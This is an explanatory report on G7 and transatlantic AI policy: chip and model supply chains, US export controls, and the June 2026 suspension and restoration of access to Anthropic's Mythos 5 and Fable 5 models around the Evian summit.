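# Transatlantic and G7 coordination on AI: rules, standards, investment and access to frontier models and chips

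## Who holds which parts of AI, and where governments coordinate

Through transatlantic and G7 coordination on artificial intelligence (AI), the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan are trying to make their AI policies compatible. Each hosts different parts of the industry. American companies train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and design most of the chips that run them. A Dutch company makes the machines that print those chips, Japanese companies supply much of the material, and customers in all of these places buy the results. The governments disagree about what rules developers should follow and who may decide whether foreign customers get models or chips. The dispute over access intensified in June 2026, when the US issued an order on the models of Anthropic, an American developer.

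### The supply chain

An AI service comes at the end of a long industrial process. Engineers use specialised software to design a processor. A factory prints the design onto silicon using lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The processor is then joined to fast memory. Data centres house and power thousands of the finished chips. Developers use the chips to train and run models, and other companies build applications on those models.

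The United States leads in chip design. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts its share at 51% and the EU's at 10% across all types of chip. The US lead is wider in AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors that do most AI work, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Britain's foothold in chip design is Arm, which sells reusable blocks of chip design. The OECD reports that Arm and two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, together have more than 60% of the market for design software and 70% of the market for such blocks.

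Arm has its headquarters in Cambridge, but its majority owner is SoftBank of Japan, so it is not obvious which country's asset it is. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record separately where a supplier has its headquarters and where the work happens. Companies headquartered in Switzerland take part in nine elements, but Switzerland hosts work on only one. Vietnam hosts work on four, but companies headquartered there take part in only one. Neither the location of a headquarters nor the location of the work proves that a government controls that part of the supply chain.

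Europe's strongest position is in lithography. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the latest chips require. Nikon and Canon of Japan also make lithography machines, but the OECD notes that neither has brought this type to market. ASML buys from a large network of suppliers and owns 24.9% of the subsidiary of Germany's Carl Zeiss that makes its optics. Japan's strength is in materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Shin-Etsu and SUMCO among the main suppliers of silicon wafers. It also lists JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu among the main suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern.

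AI chips are made mostly outside the G7. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. It also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that sets processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. A TSMC plant in the United States began operating in 2025, but one plant does not greatly change where the chips are made. An agreement among all G7 members would still leave out Taiwan and South Korea, two of the places most essential to making AI hardware.

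Several refined minerals come mainly from China. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
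| Use of frontier models | 19%, one firm | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three firms | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |

High scores matter here mainly because supply could stop. A rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by 0.1%. Without any gallium, though, a chipmaker could not make the chip.

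The low score for models should not reassure a European government much, because it is calculated by firm. When Akimitsu groups developers by country instead, the index rises to about 5,500 (a provisional figure for part of 2026), since nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. A German ministry can choose among a dozen suppliers, but most of the time it will still be choosing between two legal systems.

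The gap between the United States and its allies is widest in data centres. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) puts the EU at 5.1%, Japan at 1.6% and the United Kingdom at 1.2%, with no separate figure for Canada. The EU is less far behind in total data centre capacity, with 12 gigawatts against 39 in the United States, but it has few AI chips.

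Canada's position is harder to judge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 337 data centres there, more than in France or Japan, but warns that such counts ignore size. Companies have announced Canadian sites of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, but announced sites may not be built. Canada has an advantage in how fast a site can get electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, models the finances of data centres in different countries. In this model, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Canada and Finland rank just behind the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and Germany, where projects wait longest, comes last.

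A computer can be in one country while its users and owners are in others. Customers abroad rent many of the largest machines, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Counts of AI models differ on whether the United States or China is ahead because they use different samples. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. In Akimitsu's sample of 164 models, China leads by 79 to 68. Both samples include very few models from the other G7 members. The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) finds one European model among the top 64.

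At the last stage, applications, Europe looks much more like the United States. According to EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, European businesses have adopted AI at 101% of the American rate, and individuals in Europe use generative AI at 109% of the rate for individuals in the United States. These figures measure use, not who made the applications or who earns from them.

### Weights, remote access and export licences

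A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model without relying on its developer. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. A government that wanted to be sure of keeping an AI system in service would therefore prefer to hold the weights, though it would still need the computing power to run them.

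With remote access, the customer sends a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The provider keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, limit what an account may do, or close it. In 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count through this kind of programming interface, the most common form of release. Structured access is a narrower version in which the provider admits only named users on set conditions.

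A common arrangement falls between the two. An American company may run its model in a data centre in Frankfurt so that German customers' data stays in Germany. This helps with privacy, but the company still controls the weights and can switch the service off. Open weights avoid that problem, and many of the popular ones are Chinese. They drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Akimitsu cautions that this is a snapshot of one platform.

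Governments can also interrupt supply through export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the Department of Commerce decides on licence applications for chips. It can approve a sale, refuse it, or attach conditions about who uses the chips and for what. A licence requirement is weaker than a ban, but it makes every future shipment depend on an official decision. Refusing a licence does not stop chips the customer already has from working.

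Two features of these controls matter especially to allies. The first is that American rules can reach goods made abroad with American technology. *Global AI Governance*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, describes reports that Washington considered using this power on Dutch and Japanese chip equipment unless both governments tightened their own controls on China. The second is that controls on goods do not automatically cover services. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that US rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

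China also restricts exports. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and a year later it banned sales of both to American buyers. Akimitsu notes that gallium then became much more expensive outside China.

### The G7 and the bodies around it

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each year one of the seven holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit. France holds it in 2026. The leaders' statements have no legal force, so a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment, and a new president can drop a predecessor's project. The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies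 that develop advanced AI.

The OECD has a treaty, a secretariat in Paris and many more members than the G7, most of them rich countries. It collects data and drafts recommendations, including one from 2019 that defines an AI system. The recommendations influence officials but do not bind companies.

The EU is the only one of these bodies that makes law. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries and carries fines for violations. France, Germany and Italy cannot change it through a deal at a G7 summit, because amendments must go through the EU's legislative procedure.

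The International Organization for Standardization and its European counterparts bring together national institutes and company experts to write technical standards, for instance on how to manage the risks of an AI system. Companies follow these standards by choice until a law or contract refers to them. EU law refers to harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the law.

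### The Trade and Technology Council

For a few years the United States and the EU also had their own forum, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. American cabinet members and European commissioners chaired its first meeting, in September 2021. Its agenda included AI standards from the start, along with export controls, investment screening and supply chains.

The US-EU Trade and Technology Council's working group on AI produced two main documents, a list of AI terms with definitions that both sides accept and a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating trustworthy AI and managing its risks. The council published an updated list of terms at its sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. The European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute also agreed to open a dialogue on benchmarks and risks, according to the White House's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*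 (2024). On chips, the two sides planned a three-year extension of an early-warning system for shortages and an exchange of information about subsidies.

All of this was modest. According to the statement, the roadmap's purpose was to "minimize divergence as appropriate", and nothing in it obliged either side to change a law. Shared definitions help officials understand each other, but they could not keep the two policies aligned once one government changed its position.

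Tréhu and Jorge Ricart, writing before Donald Trump returned to office, expected the council's momentum to fade. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, the main American policy that the council had been trying to reconcile with the AI Act. The Leuven meeting appears to have been the council's last at ministerial level. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study, Giambertoni (2026) calls the existing transatlantic institutions underused and argues that they handle dialogue and joint research reasonably well but have not produced a lasting partnership that aligns resources, rules and incentives.

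### Four meanings of coordination

Politicians use "coordination" for at least four different things, and an argument for one of them is often a poor argument for another.

Common rules mean that developers face the same legal duties in several countries, or duties similar enough that one set of paperwork satisfies them all. This requires the most from governments, because legislatures have to pass the rules and then avoid diverging from them later.

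Common tests require less of governments. They agree on how to measure, for example, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and perhaps accept each other's results (mutual recognition). They can still draw different legal conclusions from the same score. Giambertoni considers four ways AI might develop and finds that shared testing and standards would probably be worthwhile for the United States in all of them. The same is true of only one other kind of cooperation, which is making the supply of lithography machines more resilient.

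Joint control of access means that governments decide together who may buy chips, use restricted models or hold their weights. A government that controls something the others need can act alone, so its allies may have no say. Pax Silica, a US-led group of states concerned with AI supply chains, touches on access, but its founding declaration of December 2025 is not binding.

Joint spending covers shared investment in data centres, chip factories and research. The Trade and Technology Council's exchange of information on chip subsidies was a very weak form of it. A stronger form would require agreement on where to build the factories and who owns their output.

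Governments can move closer in one of these areas while they disagree in another. In 2024, American and European officials were agreeing on definitions of AI terms in the same months that Washington was reportedly pressing the Netherlands over its chipmaking machinery.

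## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the G7 summit at Evian

Anthropic designed its Mythos models to find flaws in computer code. Such a model can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them, so Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the general public. Through a structured-access programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations use it to scan their own systems for weaknesses. According to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News, organisations in more than 15 countries had access by mid-June, including some in health care, communications, power and water.

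On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, and President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Over the next four weeks his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two most advanced models, let some American organisations use them again, and then lifted the restriction. The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, while both models were switched off.

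### The executive order of 2 June

The order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, is published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Much of it concerns cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists instructions to strengthen federal networks, use AI tools more for defence and prioritise cases of AI-enabled cybercrime. The part that matters to allies is Trump's instruction to agencies to create a voluntary framework for releasing the most capable models.

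The government sets a classified threshold, and any model above it is a "covered model". The developer of a covered model may give the government a preview of up to 30 days. The developer then releases the model to other "trusted partners" early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed version also gave the Secretary of Commerce a role in the consultations.

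Although this framework did not ban foreign customers, it gave American agencies access to new models before allied governments, which could not find out where the threshold lay. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the framework with EU law. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act set out its powers publicly. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reason to examine a model early, but it objects to criteria that nobody outside the US government can read.

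### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but meant for general use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter whose main instruction, quoted by RUSI, was to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

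Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the same measure as a requirement that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model, or transferring it within a country, to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The two descriptions are equivalent in practice, because a company does not yet have a licence when it first learns that it needs one. According to press reports, a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

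Lutnick's measure was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Some accounts call it an executive order. Kirton (2026), for example, writes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that Trump signed an executive order banning access for people connected to other G7 members. The only executive order was the one of 2 June, which set up a voluntary process for all developers of covered models. Lutnick's letter bound only Anthropic, so OpenAI and Google could keep serving foreign customers. Commerce did not have to publish a rule or state general criteria, and it could change the terms by sending another letter. Such a letter is therefore harder for allies to anticipate than an executive order, but easier for them to get reversed.

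To comply, Anthropic would have had to verify the nationality of every user, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Blocking foreign countries would have missed foreign nationals in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Anthropic said it could not verify nationality at short notice and switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It also said that the security concern did not warrant the government's steps, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

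The worldwide shutdown was therefore a side effect. Lutnick's letter allowed Americans to keep using the models, and a company that already checked its customers' nationality could have cut off only the foreigners. That would have been worse for Europe in one respect, because American businesses lost the models too in the worldwide shutdown and so had their own reasons to want the letter withdrawn. If developers build nationality checks to be ready for the next letter, foreign customers will lose American businesses as allies.

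Reactions in Brussels were fairly restrained. According to Euronews (2026), officials accepted that powerful models might justify security measures but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners. Lutnick's letter had not distinguished between partners and rivals, so a German hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence agency.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that law, lets Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such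 as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown finds that the letter goes beyond what Commerce had done before in several ways, including by treating a model as a controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. A turbine blueprint qualifies because an engineer needs it to build the turbine. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary in this way. The word "models" has been in the regulations' definition of technology since at least 1996, long before it could have referred to large language models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights, but the Trump administration had said it would not enforce that rule.

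The larger novelty was that Lutnick's letter treated remote access, in which the weights never leave the provider's computers, as a controlled "release". In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on those opinions for years, and all three were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

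Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give the Bureau power over remote access to controlled items. The firm reasons that Congress would not need the bill if the Bureau already had that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, which are the Bureau's reading of its own rules. Legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency arguably has, and a bill that has not passed is little evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. An agency may change its reading of its rules, but a court would expect some explanation, and Lutnick's letter to one company was an unusual way to make so large a change.

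The new reading also fitted badly with the rest of American policy. For a few weeks in June, a Canadian lawyer needed a US licence to ask Fable 5 a question, while a Chinese company could generally still rent computing power in a third country without a licence.

The letter's worldwide scope is harder to defend than its purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the provision on military intelligence names particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could reply that someone in Belgium can easily lend an account to someone in Beijing, but that would justify a worldwide licence requirement only if checks on who controls an account did not work.

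How far the precedent extends depends on what Commerce thinks it was regulating. On a broad reading, any American company that sells an AI service to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain one, might need licences. On a narrower reading, Commerce was reacting to what these two models could do to computer systems, and ordinary AI services would be unaffected. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular procedure for the future, in which the Bureau could publish the technical features that cause concern under 0Y521, its holding category for newly controlled items. Developers and foreign governments could then tell in advance which models might be restricted.

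### Evian, 15 to 17 June

The summit opened on the Monday after Lutnick's letter. At dinner that evening, representatives of several countries raised access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomatic sources told Reuters, in a story carried by Arab News, that they discussed a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government might decide which French hospitals and ministries used Mythos, whereas if the partners were companies, Washington would choose them one at a time.

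The G7 leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on Wednesday 17 June that lasted more than two hours. The French presidency had invited 12 technology executives, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), and POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* counted 11 at the table. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Arthur Mensch of Mistral came for France and Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia for the United Kingdom. Kirton says G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business executives only once before, at Deauville in 2011.

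Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that every G7 country had a company at the lunch, as did India, a guest. He takes this as a sign that the other members see dependence on the United States as a liability and want technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to keep essential technology running at home if a foreign supplier withdraws it. But attending the lunch did not give Synthesia or Mistral any say over Fable 5.

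President Macron had the strongest interest in raising the shutdown. According to the Associated Press story in Newsday, he told reporters he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light. He also promised more money for French AI as insurance. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen avoided criticising Washington and spoke of shared security interests.

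Reports differ on what the leaders said about access over lunch. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) says that Macron led talks on deploying advanced models through trusted partners. Mensch told POLITICO that the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on" and that the group had approached it through the interdependence of supply chains. RUSI states that the leaders did not discuss the directive. These accounts are consistent if the leaders discussed access in general and nobody there asked Trump to withdraw Lutnick's letter. The participants talked repeatedly about China, according to notes one of them shared with POLITICO. Trump said afterwards that his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

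In a joint statement about risks, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter quotes a commitment to share data and seek "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models. The leaders also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to improve information sharing and identify good practice "as appropriate".

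That group consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. It is a sensible body to ask whether Mythos could help someone attack a payment system, but it has no authority over exports and cannot license an American model.

Kirton offers some grounds for expecting members to do what they promised. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, where he works, scores members on whether they keep their summit commitments. Members average 74% on AI and quantum technology, and the United States scores 76%. The average for the 2025 summit's digital commitments was 91%. However, these scores depend on how much the leaders promised, and a government can comply with a commitment qualified by "as appropriate" by doing very little.

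The leaders left Evian without a trusted-partners scheme. They had not agreed on whether countries or companies would qualify, who would choose them or which models they could use. The United States did not commit to restoring access by a certain date or to warning its allies before cutting it off again. Altman and others proposed an international forum on standards for testing frontier models, and Macron said the G7 would create "a platform for cooperation and discussion" among democracies to define such standards. Ministers were to work on it in September. Macron also said he expected progress on access within weeks.

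### How Commerce lifted the controls

Washington partly eased the restrictions within weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The diplomats at Evian had used "trusted partners" to mean their own countries and companies, but by Anthropic's account, the first official use of the phrase after the summit referred to American organisations.

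Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to general use, and Anthropic resumed the expansion of Project Glasswing, which it had said would give Mythos to 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Commerce keeps the power to withdraw access when it sees fit.

| Period in June 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
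|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| From 30 June | Organisations in Project Glasswing, American and foreign | General public |

Neither the G7 statement nor any agreement with an ally played a visible part in this. According to RUSI, the White House and Anthropic had been working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. That work fits the concern behind the original letter better than anything the leaders discussed. Allied complaints may have helped, but it is hard to tell because American customers were also complaining and the administration had its own quarrel with Anthropic to settle.

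One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, had asked a judge to cancel the letter and forbid its enforcement, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. The case was still open on 30 June, and no court appears to have ruled on the letter's legality by December. American courts often decline to rule on the legality of a measure the government has withdrawn, although they can make an exception if the government is likely to repeat it. Without a ruling, Commerce can cite its June letter as a precedent, and companies can keep citing the three advisory opinions against it.

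Government concerns also forced OpenAI to stagger the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, in June, according to Axios. Mayer Brown describes what seems to be the same launch without naming the developer. On 26 June, that company said it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a few "trusted partners" that it had disclosed to officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the executive order.

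The GPT-5.6 case may be a better guide than the Anthropic order to what foreign customers can expect. Mayer Brown mentions no licence requirement for that launch, only a request. The developer had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just switched off its two most advanced models for every customer. The US government can therefore delay a model's release abroad without relying on a disputed reading of export law, and a court ruling against the letter to Anthropic would not prevent such delays.

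### What the G7 did next

On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The board would evaluate models before their release, according to La Presse Canadienne's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026). The idea came from Prime Minister Mark Carney, who wanted to copy the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. At the time, no government had set up or announced such a body.

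The formal follow-up to Evian was an online meeting of the digital ministers on 20 October, in which the United States took part. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report, describes the statement France issued as chair. The statement covers cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release, and the chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The ministers preferred to use existing bodies, such as the OECD and the international network of government AI testing institutes.

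The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models. Four channels now share this work: a digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, the Cyber Expert Group under the finance ministers, and another cyber group under the foreign ministers. A shutdown like the one in June would concern all four, and none of them is in charge. 春夏冬 reports no decision to create the high-level group, and its account of the meeting does not address who may use restricted American models.

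Macron tried a wider format on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Canada and France belong to the G7. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. The US government was not on the list, though it remained open to others. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth.

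By November, the G7 had talked a fair amount about how to test models and share warnings, as the leaders had asked, but it had made no progress on access, possibly in part because Fable 5 was available again and the subject had become less urgent. The United States also had little to gain from giving other governments a say in a decision it could make alone.

### The EU-US dialogue and European access

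The EU pursued access directly with Washington. In June the United States offered the EU a strategic partnership on AI, aimed at competition with China, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, travelled to the US for talks, according to *США запропонували Євросоюзу створити альянс у сфері ШІ для боротьби проти Китаю*, from the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua. In late June, while the US Commerce Department was still restricting both of Anthropic's models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains.

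At the start of July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle what a technology dialogue would cover, how often the two sides would meet and at what level. Axios reports that it would probably cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said beforehand that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". So the Commission would discuss American export decisions but not the AI Act, which the administration dislikes and might have wanted changed in return.

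The dialogue appears to have produced no agreement on access by early December. The American side seems to have wanted something larger. On 12 November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that Trump's plans to expand the US-led alliance had met opposition in Europe.

European organisations can take part in Project Glasswing, but Anthropic selects them individually rather than through any arrangement between governments. By the beginning of July, the Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, but was still trying to get Mythos. Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic.

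The Commission, according to Reuters, wants to study what Mythos means for Europe's security, whereas a power company needs the model to search its own software for flaws. The Commission's work may require broader access and the freedom to try things that Anthropic normally blocks. Developers are also wary of the AI Office, as RUSI points out, because it is a regulator and might later draw on what it learns as a partner when it enforces the rules. The Commission does not appear to have announced since July that it has obtained Mythos.

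## The case for a US-led coalition or a common forum

At the Evian lunch, the heads of three leading AI developers told the G7 leaders how they thought democracies should govern AI together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead a coalition, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum on testing. Members of Amodei's coalition would work together to control access to chips and the most capable models. Altman's forum would measure what models can do and leave decisions about access to each government.

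### The proposals

The lunch was closed to the press, and some of the executives' remarks are known only through unnamed sources. Two of these sources told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. One of the two said Amodei had in mind cooperation on structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

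The Financial Times also relied on unnamed people for its report that Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to National Technology News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei tells G7 to 'resist temptation to splinter' over AI*. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed that phrase and remarks by Altman and Hassabis without giving its sources. Altman's speech is the best documented of the three because OpenAI released excerpts, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

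Amodei and Hassabis have both published fuller versions under their own names. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He argues that democracies should therefore share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They should also defend one another against AI-enabled attacks and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country prepared to meet its standards, ideally including the whole world in the end. Excluding countries is therefore partly a way to bargain with them.

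The idea of a democratic coalition on frontier AI predates the Evian summit. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, two of the paper's four authors, are among the people Amodei thanks for comments on his essay.

Members would also adopt versions of the domestic law that Amodei wants. Independent testers would check every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Governments could block the release of a model that failed. The United States, which is supposed to lead the coalition, would not currently qualify for it because the federal process that Trump created on 2 June is voluntary.

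In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Hassabis proposes a narrower arrangement, a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private, industry-funded body that regulates Wall Street firms under government oversight. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and it could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

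Hassabis calls this American effort a starting point for shared international standards. The framework could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and his essay does not propose keeping China out. He agrees with Amodei that the United States should lead, but most of the work he describes is closer to Altman's proposal.

Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion that establishes globally accepted standards for testing". It would also provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. The best argument for such a forum is that it could be useful without requiring much of its members. Few governments have the staff and computing power to check a developer's statements about a new model, so they could pool both. If a test result were worrying, France could ban the model and Japan could warn its hospitals. Neither would have to change its export policy,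 and a government that distrusted Washington could still take part.

Accounts of the lunch differ on how far apart Altman and Amodei were. Sky News' *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that Amodei called for democracies to control access and "isolate common adversaries", while Altman rejected this and wanted everyone on earth to benefit once guardrails were in place. Altman also warned that AI's real risks could become an excuse for concentrating power. But the Financial Times reported that he supported Amodei's plea for unity and wanted every country in the room to have AI tools for cyber defence. The two men probably agree about cooperation within the G7 but disagree about how to treat countries outside it.

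PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes a US-led coalition without China, "a kind of NATO for AI", to all three executives, but CNBC's source attributed the exclusion of China to Amodei alone. Still, OpenAI has not been entirely clear about who could join Altman's forum. Altman spoke of "globally accepted" standards. But according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a space for "the different democratic countries" and said the United States would lead it. The forum might therefore begin with the same members as the coalition.

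### Carney's response

Two unnamed people told CNBC that Carney had agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. His office did not immediately respond to CNBC's questions. Lehane said on the record that non-US leaders had accepted that the United States could play the main role in setting standards. That is a smaller concession, and Lehane's company wanted it.

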